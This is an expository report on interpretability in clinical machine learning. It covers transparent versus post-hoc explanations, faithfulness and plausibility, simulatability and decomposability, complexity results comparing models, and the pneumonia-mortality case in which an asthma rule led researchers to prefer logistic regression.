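# Transparent models and post-hoc explanations in clinical machine learning

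## Clinical prediction models and two meanings of interpretability

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes facts about a patient and returns a probability. A diagnostic model estimates the chance that the patient has a disease now, and a prognostic model estimates the chance of a later event, such as a relapse or death. Many newer models come from machine learning, in which a computer works out the formula from past cases. Some of these contain millions of numbers, so nobody can follow how they get from an X-ray to a probability. Doctors, regulators and researchers have therefore asked for "interpretable" models. The word can refer to a model whose workings people can understand, or to a model that someone explains after training it, whether or not anyone understands the model itself.

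### How researchers build and test a model

Researchers build a clinical prediction model from data on past patients whose outcomes they know. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked example in which the patients have relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis and the outcome is a relapse. The model's inputs, called predictors, are facts available when the prediction is made. A fitting procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions match the known outcomes as closely as possible. A model with many parameters, fitted to few patients, can match its training data very well and then fail on new patients, which statisticians call overfitting. Researchers therefore test the model on patients whose data they left out of the fitting. External validation is a harder test that uses patients from another place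 or time.

The procedure is the same for images, with pixels as the inputs. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from American hospital systems. They started with a network that others had trained on everyday photographs and adjusted it to X-rays. Most of the labels ("pneumonia" or "no pneumonia") came from software that searched the radiologists' written reports, so the network was trained to reproduce what radiologists had written.

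Three kinds of model come up repeatedly in this field. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

Here the x's are the patient's inputs and the b's are the parameters. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether diastolic blood pressure is over 150, with a prediction at the end of each branch. A deep network passes the inputs through many layers of weighted sums, each computed from the previous layer's output, so the final probability depends on intermediate quantities that nobody chose or named.

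Two measures of performance matter most for what follows. The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk will turn out to have the disease. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, calculated both measures for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, its AUROC was 0.91, but the number of cancers was 23% higher than the sum of its predicted risks. A model can have the same AUROC with much worse calibration. Dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the ranking,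 and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but no woman's risk could exceed 1%, and a surgeon who reserves advanced surgery for risks of 10% or more would never perform it.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Neither measure shows how a model arrives at its predictions. In the mid-2010s many papers offered "interpretable" models to address this, often without defining the term. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton concluded in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that the word was being used for several ideas, which he sorted under two questions.

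A model is transparent if a person can understand how it works, whether as a whole, part by part, or through its training procedure. Post-hoc explanations provide other information about a model and its predictions, such as a heat map of the influential regions of an X-ray, a list of similar past patients, or a written rationale. They need not reveal how the model works, but they are attractive because people can apply them to an existing opaque model without losing accuracy.

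Doctors are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but nobody can inspect the brain process that produced it. Lipton points out that the decision and the explanation may come from different processes.

He adds that the division "is not absolute". Some techniques used after training are meant to identify what particular parameters do, and knowing what they do is a form of transparency.

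### Why people ask for interpretability

The AUROC and most similar scores depend only on a model's predictions and the true outcomes. Lipton infers that people who also ask how a model works have some objective that the score leaves out, or expect the model to meet conditions unlike those of the test. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a similar diagnosis, which they call "incompleteness". Their clinical example is a system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. They distinguish incompleteness from ordinary uncertainty because statisticians can quantify the error from a small sample but not a goal that was left out of the problem.

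A clinical prediction model can be accurate, and stay accurate in use, without benefiting patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, and decides to keep it for those with the longest expected survival. Its model predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours do die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients it helped most. They now die sooner still, and the model separates them from patients with slow-growing tumours even better than before.

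The story is hypothetical, but van Amsterdam and colleagues proved for a simple set-up (one two-valued input, and a past policy of treating everyone or no one) that a non-trivial set of models behaves this way, and their simulations produced such cases without extreme treatment effects. The hospital's model had a single input, so it was already about as transparent as a model can be. Interpretability would not have helped much, because the hospital was missing a fact about radiotherapy.

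A mismatch between score and purpose explains why people want interpretability, but interpretability may not fix the mismatch. How much it could help depends on the purpose, and Lipton found five in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making.

Trust is the vaguest of them. If it only means confidence that a model performs well, good test results should be enough and interpretability adds nothing. Lipton offers a more useful reading, in which trust means being comfortable with giving a model control. Trust then depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If a network misses only pneumonias that radiologists also miss, a hospital would miss no more of them by letting it read the X-rays alone. But human supervision is still useful if the network misses pneumonias that any radiologist would see, no matter how high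 its AUROC is.

People who look for causality in a model want to know what would happen if they intervened, which prediction models generally cannot supply. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) took a model of cardiovascular risk, fitted to the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, and entered the details of a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs. Her predicted five-year risk was 11%, but it fell to 8% when they switched the drugs to "no" and kept everything else the same. This is no reason to stop the drugs, because doctors had probably prescribed them to people with earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which raise the risk by themselves and which the model did not include. In another of their cases, a model of covid-19 deaths in the United Kingdom gave current smokers a lower risk than non-smokers, probably because it also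 contained respiratory diseases that smoking causes, which hid part of the harm. Its developers warned against a causal reading, but policy-makers at first took the smoking coefficient, which anyone could read off, to mean that smoking was protective, and France came close to leaving smokers out of its shielding policy.

Transferability means that a model keeps working when conditions change. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospital systems that had supplied its training images, but 0.815 on patients from a third. In one of the training systems 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, and in the other 1.2%, so a model could do well just by telling the two systems apart. Ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUROC of 0.861, and a network trained to identify the system from the X-ray was right more than 99.9%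 of the time. When the researchers resampled the training data so that pneumonia was equally common in both systems, the gap between internal and external performance disappeared, which is good evidence that the difference in prevalence had caused it. Lipton's example of a transferability problem is a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death because hospitals had treated them more aggressively.

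Informativeness is a more modest aim. A model's output is often only advice to a doctor, who makes the decision. A probability alone is hard for the doctor to combine with what they already know. A diagnostic model can help by also showing similar past cases, even if these reveal nothing about how the model works.

Overall accuracy offers less reassurance about fairness than about any other aim. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested a network trained on chest X-rays and their accompanying reports. On a set of 666 images it matched or beat board-certified radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.938 for fluid around the lungs. But its rate of missed findings varied much more between groups of patients than the radiologists' did, and it was more likely to wrongly label women, younger adults and Black patients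 as healthy. On a Spanish dataset, the gap between women and men reached 24.1 percentage points for one finding, multiple nodules. Yang and colleagues measured these gaps by counting errors in each group, which requires patient data but no interpretation of the model. Interpretation is needed at the next step, to find out where the gaps come from.

### What doctors want, and whether people are opaque too

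All five aims are researchers' assumptions about what users want. The title of Lipton's *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) is a stock line he heard at machine-learning conferences, where people said that doctors will not accept a network's conclusion about a cancer without an explanation, even if it is right. Lipton complained that few of the people who repeated this line "have bothered to ask" what doctors want. His complaint is now somewhat dated, because Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, reviewed sixteen studies that showed such systems to hospital staff and asked for their views.

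In the same essay, Lipton argues that people can explain their actions by drawing on a broad knowledge of how the world works. This is his reply to sceptics who say that we already trust doctors, whose brains are opaque, and so should not demand more of a machine. For example, every speaker at the conference could explain how submitting a paper led to a trip to California. Even people who deny that humans can explain themselves ask others for reasons every day. By contrast, a linear model is simple but gives no explanation of what in the world its predictions depend on. It also shares faults that critics tend to blame on neural networks, such as the failure to separate essential from spurious correlations.

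This reply seems right about explanations that connect a decision to facts about the world. But it does not show that the reasons a doctor gives are the ones that produced the diagnosis, and Lipton concedes that people may lie and that their explanations may be incomplete.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Language model researchers call these two qualities plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce sentences that sound like them, but nothing in that training ties the sentences to what the predicting model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful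 explanation may be the worst case in high-stakes decisions, because the reader believes it.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure its faithfulness, because if they knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Better decisions do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights reflect nothing of how the model reached its answer. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* similarly complains that researchers have dodged the question of whether explanations are correct, sometimes by asking people which ones they prefer.

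Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models that their designers call inherently interpretable, because that claim also has to be checked. They want to know how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than whether it is perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so it must leave something out, and a critic can nearly always find a case where it fails.

### Three levels of evaluation

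Evidence about interpretability therefore comes in several kinds, and Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 scheme is still a convenient way to sort it. At the most demanding level, real users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation, and researchers compare the results. At the middle level, people, often without medical training, do a simplified task, such as using an input and an explanation to predict the model's output, or saying what would have to change for the output to change. The third level involves no people. Researchers calculate a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of inputs a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in tracks something people can use.

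Most research on explainable AI has proceeded without those experiments. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, had tested their method with people. The search relied on words in titles and abstracts, so it must have missed some papers that had done so, but even a tenfold undercount would bring the share only to 7%. Many of the tests it found asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable, which measures plausibility at best.

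The levels also measure different things, so a good result at one does not imply a good result at another. An experiment with doctors on real cases can show that an explanation improves their diagnoses, but the random punctuation example shows why it cannot establish that the explanation is faithful. Researchers can test faithfulness computationally, without people, for instance by deleting the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the prediction changes, though they would still not know whether a doctor would understand the explanation or diagnose better with it.

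## What it takes for a model to be transparent

Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency: simulatability for the whole model, decomposability for its parts, and algorithmic transparency for its training procedure. A model can have one without the other two, so a claim that a model is transparent is incomplete unless it specifies the level.

### Simulatability

A model is simulatable if a person can take a patient's data and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The clearest examples in medicine are point scores, which add up a small whole number for each finding. Here is an invented score, with no clinical standing, for the risk of dying within 30 days of admission with pneumonia.

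| Finding | Points | This patient | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 70 or over | 2 | 78 | 2 |
| Breathing rate of 30 or more a minute | 2 | 24 | 0 |
| New confusion | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Systolic blood pressure below 90 | 3 | 118 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation below 92% | 1 | 90% | 1 |

A total of 0 or 1 means a risk of 2%, a total of 2 to 4 means 8%, a total of 5 to 7 means 20%, and anything higher means 45%. This patient has 6 points, so her risk is 20%.

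Besides checking the sum, her doctor can see how much a single finding matters. If the confusion turns out to be long-standing dementia, she loses three points and her risk falls to 8%, so that entry is worth checking again. The doctor can also see that the score leaves out lung cancer, so if she has it, 20% is probably too low. Because five yes-or-no findings allow only 32 combinations, anyone could write out the score's prediction for every possible patient in a few minutes. This doesn't show that the predictions are right. These points were not based on any data, and they are just as easy to add up as points that an algorithm has fitted to thousands of patients.

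A logistic regression with 300 inputs uses the formula given earlier, with 300 weights. Calculating a prediction by hand would take 300 multiplications by decimal numbers, 300 additions and an exponential. At ten seconds per input, that takes 50 minutes, and one mistake would make the answer wrong. Each step is easy, but no doctor would do the whole calculation, and one who did would still not understand the model as a whole. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, acknowledges that regressions with hundreds of inputs and complex interactions lose much of their interpretability. One remedy it mentions is the lasso, a fitting method that shrinks many of the weights to exactly zero.

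Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently simulatable. A long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Belle and Papantonis (2020) similarly write in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* that a network with no hidden layers may be simple enough to simulate. With the usual output function, such a network is a logistic regression. But a doctor cannot simulate even a simple model without seeing its formula, which the vendors of some commercial sepsis scores keep secret.

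Decision trees complicate the definition because even a very large tree can take little work to use. A full binary tree of depth 20 has 1,048,576 leaves, but a prediction for one patient needs only 20 comparisons. Lipton therefore suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for one prediction. In a linear model, size and computation increase together, since every prediction uses every weight. With the deep tree, a doctor can check the 20 answers for one patient and catch a wrong entry, but the next patient may differ in one answer and end up in a branch that nobody has read.

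*Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) proposes a single count, called decision complexity, for comparing different types of model. For a tree it is the number of nodes, for a random forest the sum of the nodes in all its trees, and for a neural network the number of connections. The count measures total size, which can be a misleading guide to what people find easy. The depth-20 tree scores 2,097,151, while a network with five inputs, three hidden units and one output scores 18. Yet most people would find the tree's 20 yes-or-no questions easier than the network's 18 multiplications and four non-linear functions.

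Lipton admits that "reasonable" time is subjective, but thinks human cognition is limited enough to keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude. That range is too wide to be useful here, because the five-item score and the 300-input regression are less than two orders of magnitude apart. Honegger (2018), in the master's thesis *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, suggests that a person of normal cognition can simulate a linear regression with at most two variables, or a decision tree of depth 2 with four leaves. He bases these limits on short-term memory and does not test them on anyone. They may be about right for what people can hold in their heads, but they would exclude the five-item score, which is easy with a pencil. Experiments in which people try to simulate models are a better basis for a threshold than intuition. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*,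 avoids setting a threshold by treating understanding as a matter of degree, which falls as the number of inputs grows.

### Decomposability

A model is decomposable if a person can understand what each input, parameter and calculation means. The 300-input regression, which fails the previous test, can pass this one if its inputs are ordinary measurements. A kidney specialist can then look up the weight for creatinine and check whether its sign makes sense, without reading the other 299 weights.

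The opposite case is a model that is small but made of meaningless parts. *Interpretability in ML*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a decision tree of depth 3 that recognises handwritten digits from 784 greyscale pixel values. Anyone could follow it, since each image needs at most three comparisons, but it is unclear why those pixels and cut-offs distinguish the digits. The tree was right half the time, and a tree of the same size that used features people can name, such as the number of corners, did much worse. The pixel tree is simulatable but not decomposable, so it is a counterexample to the view in some surveys that the three levels are nested, with every simulatable model also decomposable.

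A weight takes care to interpret even when its input is familiar. In logistic regression, a weight of 0.7 doubles the odds of the outcome for each one-unit increase in the input, which raises a 2% risk to about 4% but a 50% risk to about 67%. The weight also depends on the input's units. A weight of 0.88 for creatinine in milligrams per decilitre becomes 0.01 in micromoles per litre, with identical predictions. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023) lists the usual reasons for calling linear regression interpretable, including that inputs with larger weights affect the result more, and warns against treating linear models as a "gold standard".

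A more serious problem is that a weight depends on which other inputs are in the model. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

| Flu cases | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 80 of 800 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Younger people | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
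| Everyone | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 46 of 1,000 (4.6%) |

Vaccinated people have less flu in each age group but more flu overall, because most of them are old and old people catch flu more often. A logistic regression that predicts flu from vaccination alone gives vaccination a weight of +0.62. Adding an input for older age changes that weight to −0.48.

Both weights are valid. The positive weight is correct for guessing who has flu from vaccination records alone. But a doctor who mistook it for the effect of the vaccine would stop vaccinating people, and the negative weight might change again if the model included immune deficiency. Smoking and blood pressure drugs raised the same difficulty in the cardiovascular and covid-19 models described earlier.

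Räz grants that this is a real problem but sees it as a problem of understanding with a model, which means using the model to learn about the world. He separates this from understanding of a model, which means grasping the function it computes. Both flu models are clear as functions. The distinction seems right, and it shows how little decomposability guarantees, since a doctor who reads the weight can know exactly how the model treats vaccination and still know nothing about whether to vaccinate.

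A linear model can also rely on irrelevant inputs when the true relationship is curved. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) compared a lasso logistic regression with gradient boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. The researchers used mortality data in a set-up where only age and body mass index should have mattered. As they made the true relationship less linear, the regression began to use irrelevant inputs. They concluded that boosted trees are preferable even at equal accuracy, because the trees' connection to the data is more interpretable. This is a good reason to distrust the weights of a linear model that fits badly, but it does not make boosted trees transparent. There are usually far too many trees to follow, so people have to rely on post-hoc explanations to see which inputs matter.

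### Algorithmic transparency

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. The standard example is a linear model, for which mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution, whatever the data. For logistic regression this needs a small addition called regularisation, which penalises large weights. Training then looks for the parameters that minimise

L(b) = Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(b₀ + b₁xᵢ₁ + … + bₖxᵢₖ))) + λ(b₁² + … + bₖ²)

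Here yᵢ is 1 if patient i had the outcome and −1 if not, and λ is a positive number that the researchers choose. The sum over patients is small when the predicted risks fit the outcomes. It is also convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The penalty curves upwards in every weight, and the sum and the penalty together form a bowl. The bowl cannot have two lowest points, because the point halfway between them would be lower still. As long as the data include patients with and without the outcome, there is exactly one best set of parameters, and standard methods that keep moving downhill will approach it from any starting point.

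Plain logistic regression needs the penalty because it can fail in two ways. If the data contain body weight in both kilograms and pounds, the model can divide the effect of body weight between the two variables in infinitely many ways without changing a prediction. And if every patient with some finding died and every patient without it survived, the fit keeps improving as the coefficient for that finding grows, so the coefficient has no best value. The penalty gives a single solution in both cases, but that solution depends on the choice of λ.

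A deep network has no such guarantee. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the network's parameters but not the function it computes, so there is more than one best solution. Halfway between two such solutions, the swapped units have identical weights and act as a single unit, so the network usually fits worse there. The loss surface therefore cannot be a bowl. It can also have low points at which the network computes different functions. Where training ends up depends on the random numbers it starts from and the order in which it goes through the data, so two runs can produce networks that have the same AUROC but give different predictions for individual patients.

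In 2016 Lipton wrote that the methods used to train neural networks were powerful, but that nobody understood how they worked or could guarantee in advance that they would succeed on a new problem. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) reported a related gap. Mathematicians had no widely accepted explanation for why networks can keep improving on new data as they are made larger, even when they have in effect memorised their training data.

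Decision trees fall in between. Räz describes the usual procedure for building one, which tries every input and every cut-off, keeps the split that reduces the error most, and repeats this within each of the two resulting groups. The procedure is easy to describe, but small changes in the training data can produce a different tree. Even a tree small enough to fit on a card may therefore be less stable than a regression too complex to work out by hand.

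Belle and Papantonis define algorithmic transparency differently from Lipton, as the ability to understand the procedure by which a model generates its output. Their example is nearest neighbours, which finds the most similar past case and copies its label. Because their definition concerns prediction rather than training, it makes algorithmic transparency hard to distinguish from simulatability, so this report uses Lipton's definition.

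The guarantee that the same data and settings give the same weights matters to clinicians mainly when someone refits the model. If a hospital updates a regularised regression with this year's patients and the weight for age doubles, the change must come from the data or the settings, not from chance in training. Auditors with the same data and settings can also reproduce the model.

But the guarantee covers only the mathematical problem that the researchers set, so a model can reach the unique optimum and still be useless or dangerous for the decision at hand. If the researchers leave age out of the flu data and use a small penalty, training will converge on a weight close to +0.62 every time. It will converge just as reliably when labels contain mistakes or when X-ray markers reveal which hospital a patient attended.

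### Linear models and deep networks

Lipton uses the three levels to argue that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks, contrary to common belief, because which is more interpretable depends on the level. He accepts that linear models are more algorithmically transparent. But simulatability depends on size, so a regression with 300 inputs is less simulatable than a network with 18 connections.

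Lipton's case on decomposability is weaker. He argues that deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed inputs, which people can understand, while linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well. In his study of clinical time series with Kale and Wetzel, linear models could approach the performance of recurrent networks (which read measurements in sequence) only by losing decomposability. But his own definition of decomposability requires meaningful parameters and calculations as well as meaningful inputs. A recurrent network that reads a patient's temperature chart has clear inputs but fails this definition because nobody can interpret its thousands of weights. A linear model on engineered inputs also fails, because its weights, though clear, are attached to obscure quantities.

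If both models have the same inputs, the linear one is at least as transparent on every level. Lipton's conclusion still holds because developers seldom choose between the two on the same inputs. They use deep networks for images and long records, where a linear model on the same raw inputs would perform badly. Lipton also notes that deep networks have an advantage in some post-hoc explanations, because they learn representations that people can visualise or cluster.

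In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) tested the common belief mathematically by asking how much computation is needed, in the worst case, to answer certain questions about a model's prediction. All the models they studied have yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

The invented point score can illustrate the questions, if a total of 5 or more counts as high risk. The patient with 6 points is high-risk. The smallest change that would alter this involves one finding, since without the confusion she would have 3 points. Her age and confusion are the smallest set of her findings that makes her high-risk whatever the other answers are, because together they make 5 points. If the doctor knows only that a patient is newly confused, 14 of the 16 possible combinations of the other findings make the patient high-risk. The two exceptions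 are having none of them and having low oxygen alone.

With five inputs these questions are trivial. Barceló and colleagues proved how the difficulty grows for large models.

| Question | Linear models | Decision diagrams (including trees) | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that alters the answer | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of findings that settles it | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
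| Number of combinations that get a "yes" | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows at a manageable rate. Nobody knows a method for solving an NP-complete problem that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are harder still.

The linear models do better on two questions and equally well on the third. To find the smallest change, a computer can rank the inputs by how much each supports the current answer and flip them in that order until the answer changes. Counting is hard because the weights can be arbitrary numbers, but if they are small whole-number points, a computer can tally how many combinations of inputs reach each total.

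In this set-up a linear model is a network without hidden layers, so networks as a class cannot be easier than linear models in the worst case. The theorem further shows that networks are strictly harder on two questions, provided the standard assumptions of complexity theory hold. This supports the common belief but does not refute Lipton. The theorem compares classes of models, so a particular small network may still be easier than a particular large regression. It also concerns post-hoc questions that a computer answers, whereas Lipton's levels concern what a person can follow. Barceló and colleagues do not present their measure as the right definition of interpretability, and they note that the ranking depends on the questions chosen. For example, linear models are easier than decision diagrams on one question and harder on another.

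Later theorems complicate the ranking. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compares sets of inputs that determine the prediction for one patient with sets that determine it for every patient. The smallest set for every patient is harder to find than the smallest set for one patient in linear models, but easier in decision trees and neural networks. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies ensembles, which combine the outputs of several simpler models. A computer can produce various kinds of explanation in polynomial time for an ensemble of a few decision trees, but the same does not hold for an ensemble of a few linear models, even though it can explain each linear model quickly.

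### "The Allure of Simplicity" and a reply

Grote thinks opacity is a problem only when it gets in the way of some purpose, and he identifies two such purposes in medicine. Developers need to know whether a model will work outside the setting where they trained it, and clinicians need to combine its output sensibly with their own judgement.

Grote then questions how much simple models can do for either purpose. He argues that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in other settings. Developers might achieve this with larger and more varied data instead, and a person who can see every input may still be unable to tell which associations are spurious, because medical knowledge is incomplete. A decision tree with enough nodes is as hard to understand as an opaque model. Grote also doubts that a regression or a tree could replace a deep network that performs extremely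 well on a clinical task.

For these reasons Grote distinguishes a strong form of "interpretability by design", which uses only simple models such as regressions and trees, from a moderate form, which builds readable components into a deep network. His main example is a network for mammograms that compares the edge of a breast lesion with typical examples learned partly from radiologists' markings. But the moderate form has its own conceptual problem. Grote asks whether a heat map built into the last layers of a network is a more faithful or robust explanation than one added afterwards. The answer depends on where the model ends and the explanation begins, which nobody has clearly defined.

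He nevertheless defends interpretability by design, mostly in its moderate form. He expects models that incorporate medical knowledge to be more stable from one hospital to the next, and he would rather have a model that people understand reasonably well than one that performs brilliantly under some conditions and fails badly under others. He admits that this preference may be a matter of values.

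Grote also considers the view, which he traces to the philosopher Alex John London, that doctors need not understand a model if trials show it benefits patients. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanisms are unclear. Grote replies that drug trial results usually carry over to other hospitals better than results from trials of prediction models. A model for diabetic eye disease had surpassed specialists during development, but in one Thai hospital it could not grade many eye photographs because the lighting was poor. This is a fair objection to relying on a single trial, but a weaker argument for transparency, because a hospital could also respond by testing the model on its own equipment and patients.

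Räz gives the best reply to the conceptual worries, although he did not write it as a response to Grote. Grote argues that the line between interpretable and opaque models is categorical rather than gradual. He cites the mixed models as support, which is odd, since they look like intermediate cases. Räz thinks the line is gradual. On his view, a person understands a model to the extent that they can grasp the function it computes, for instance by predicting how the output will change when an input changes, or by anticipating the function's general behaviour from a graph without calculating anything. A tree with a thousand nodes then poses no paradox, because people can understand it less well than a tree with four.

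Räz also explains why nobody has found a single definition that covers all simple models. People understand a linear model from the bottom up, because a change in one input has the same effect everywhere, so they can learn how the whole model behaves from how it behaves at one point. (In logistic regression this is true of the log-odds, but not of the risk itself.) They understand a tree from the top down, by seeing how it divides patients into groups, and they can't infer its behaviour in one group from its behaviour in another. Multivariate adaptive regression splines combine features of both. The method builds curves out of straight segments, then removes pieces according to a penalty that counts both the terms in the formula and the places where the segments join. No theory determines how much weight each count should have relative to the other. Simplicity is therefore at least two quantities,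 each clear enough within its own family of models.

This account also suggests a way to deal with Grote's question about built-in maps, though Räz does not apply it to them. A map that lets a radiologist predict how the network's output would change if the lesion had a smoother edge gives the radiologist some understanding of the function. Building a map into the network achieves little if it does not allow such predictions.

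Räz defends the concept of interpretability but doesn't show that it helps patients. He deliberately sets aside how models relate to the world, and both of Grote's purposes depend on that relation. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) argue in *Critical Engagement* that doctors who understand how a model arrives at its recommendations can engage with it critically, which benefits both doctors and patients. This is plausible for the five-item score, where the doctor could see that one doubtful entry raised the risk from 8% to 20%. Whether doctors challenge transparent models more often when the models are wrong is an empirical question, and Grote noted that nobody had yet shown that the mammogram network reduced diagnostic errors.

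## Reading fitted clinical models: what inspection has found and missed

Most of the evidence that reading a transparent model can prevent harm comes from case reports in which researchers inspected a fitted model and found a flaw. The best-known case involves models that predicted pneumonia deaths.

### The pneumonia project

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients had died. The researchers fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a logistic regression, a set of if-then rules and a neural network with about 600 weights.

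All of these patients had been in hospital, so the data could not show how they would have fared at home. The researchers had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. A trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home could have tested this assumption, but the researchers ruled it out because it would have left some severely ill people without hospital care.

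The rules came from a program that Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. One rule predicted a low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. At one setting, the rules labelled 1,521 of the test patients low-risk, and only 15 of them died.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's datasets, the program also produced a rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana had worked on the project, but the rule does not appear in either of the 1990s papers.

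The rule contradicts medical knowledge, since asthma should make pneumonia more dangerous, but it matched the data. Caruana and colleagues say, without giving figures, that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The low risk was a fair prediction for asthma patients who received that treatment. But the project's goal was to use the predictions to decide who needed a hospital bed, and a doctor who sent asthma patients home because of their low predicted risk would deprive them of the treatment that had kept the risk low.

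The neural networks were the most accurate models, but the team decided not to try them on patients. The networks had learned from the same data, so they had presumably picked up the asthma pattern too. The team knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they worried about patterns nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received more aggressive treatment, for example, a network might rate them as low-risk without anyone realising. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also given asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

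Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset the networks had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but choosing regression probably sacrificed much less accuracy than this gap suggests. The figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which studied 2,287 other patients and predicted severe complications and some intensive care admissions as well as deaths. The regression in that paper reached 0.828 with 1,200 training patients but fell to 0.774 with 1,601, perhaps because of how the researchers selected its inputs. A set of 35 rules reached 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the best network's 0.863. On the larger dataset, the networks beat logistic regression by only about 0.02.

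The team could also have checked a network for the asthma pattern by switching the asthma input on and off for every patient and averaging the change in predicted risk. Repeating this for all 46 inputs would have been practical. But this check can miss patterns that depend on a combination of inputs, and 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs and even more combinations of three or more.

### An additive model of the same patients

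An additive model avoids this problem by allowing only a short, visible list of combinations. Caruana and colleagues fitted one to the same 14,199 patients, with the original division into training and test sets. Its formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the risk of death, the left side is the log-odds of death, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve that converts one input, such as age, into an amount to add to the log-odds. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a selected pair of inputs, and readers can view it as a coloured grid.

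Suppose a patient starts at log-odds of −2.2, which is a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, raising the risk to 14%. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1 more, raising the risk to about 30% or higher. A doctor can see where the 30% came from by looking up the patient's place on each curve.

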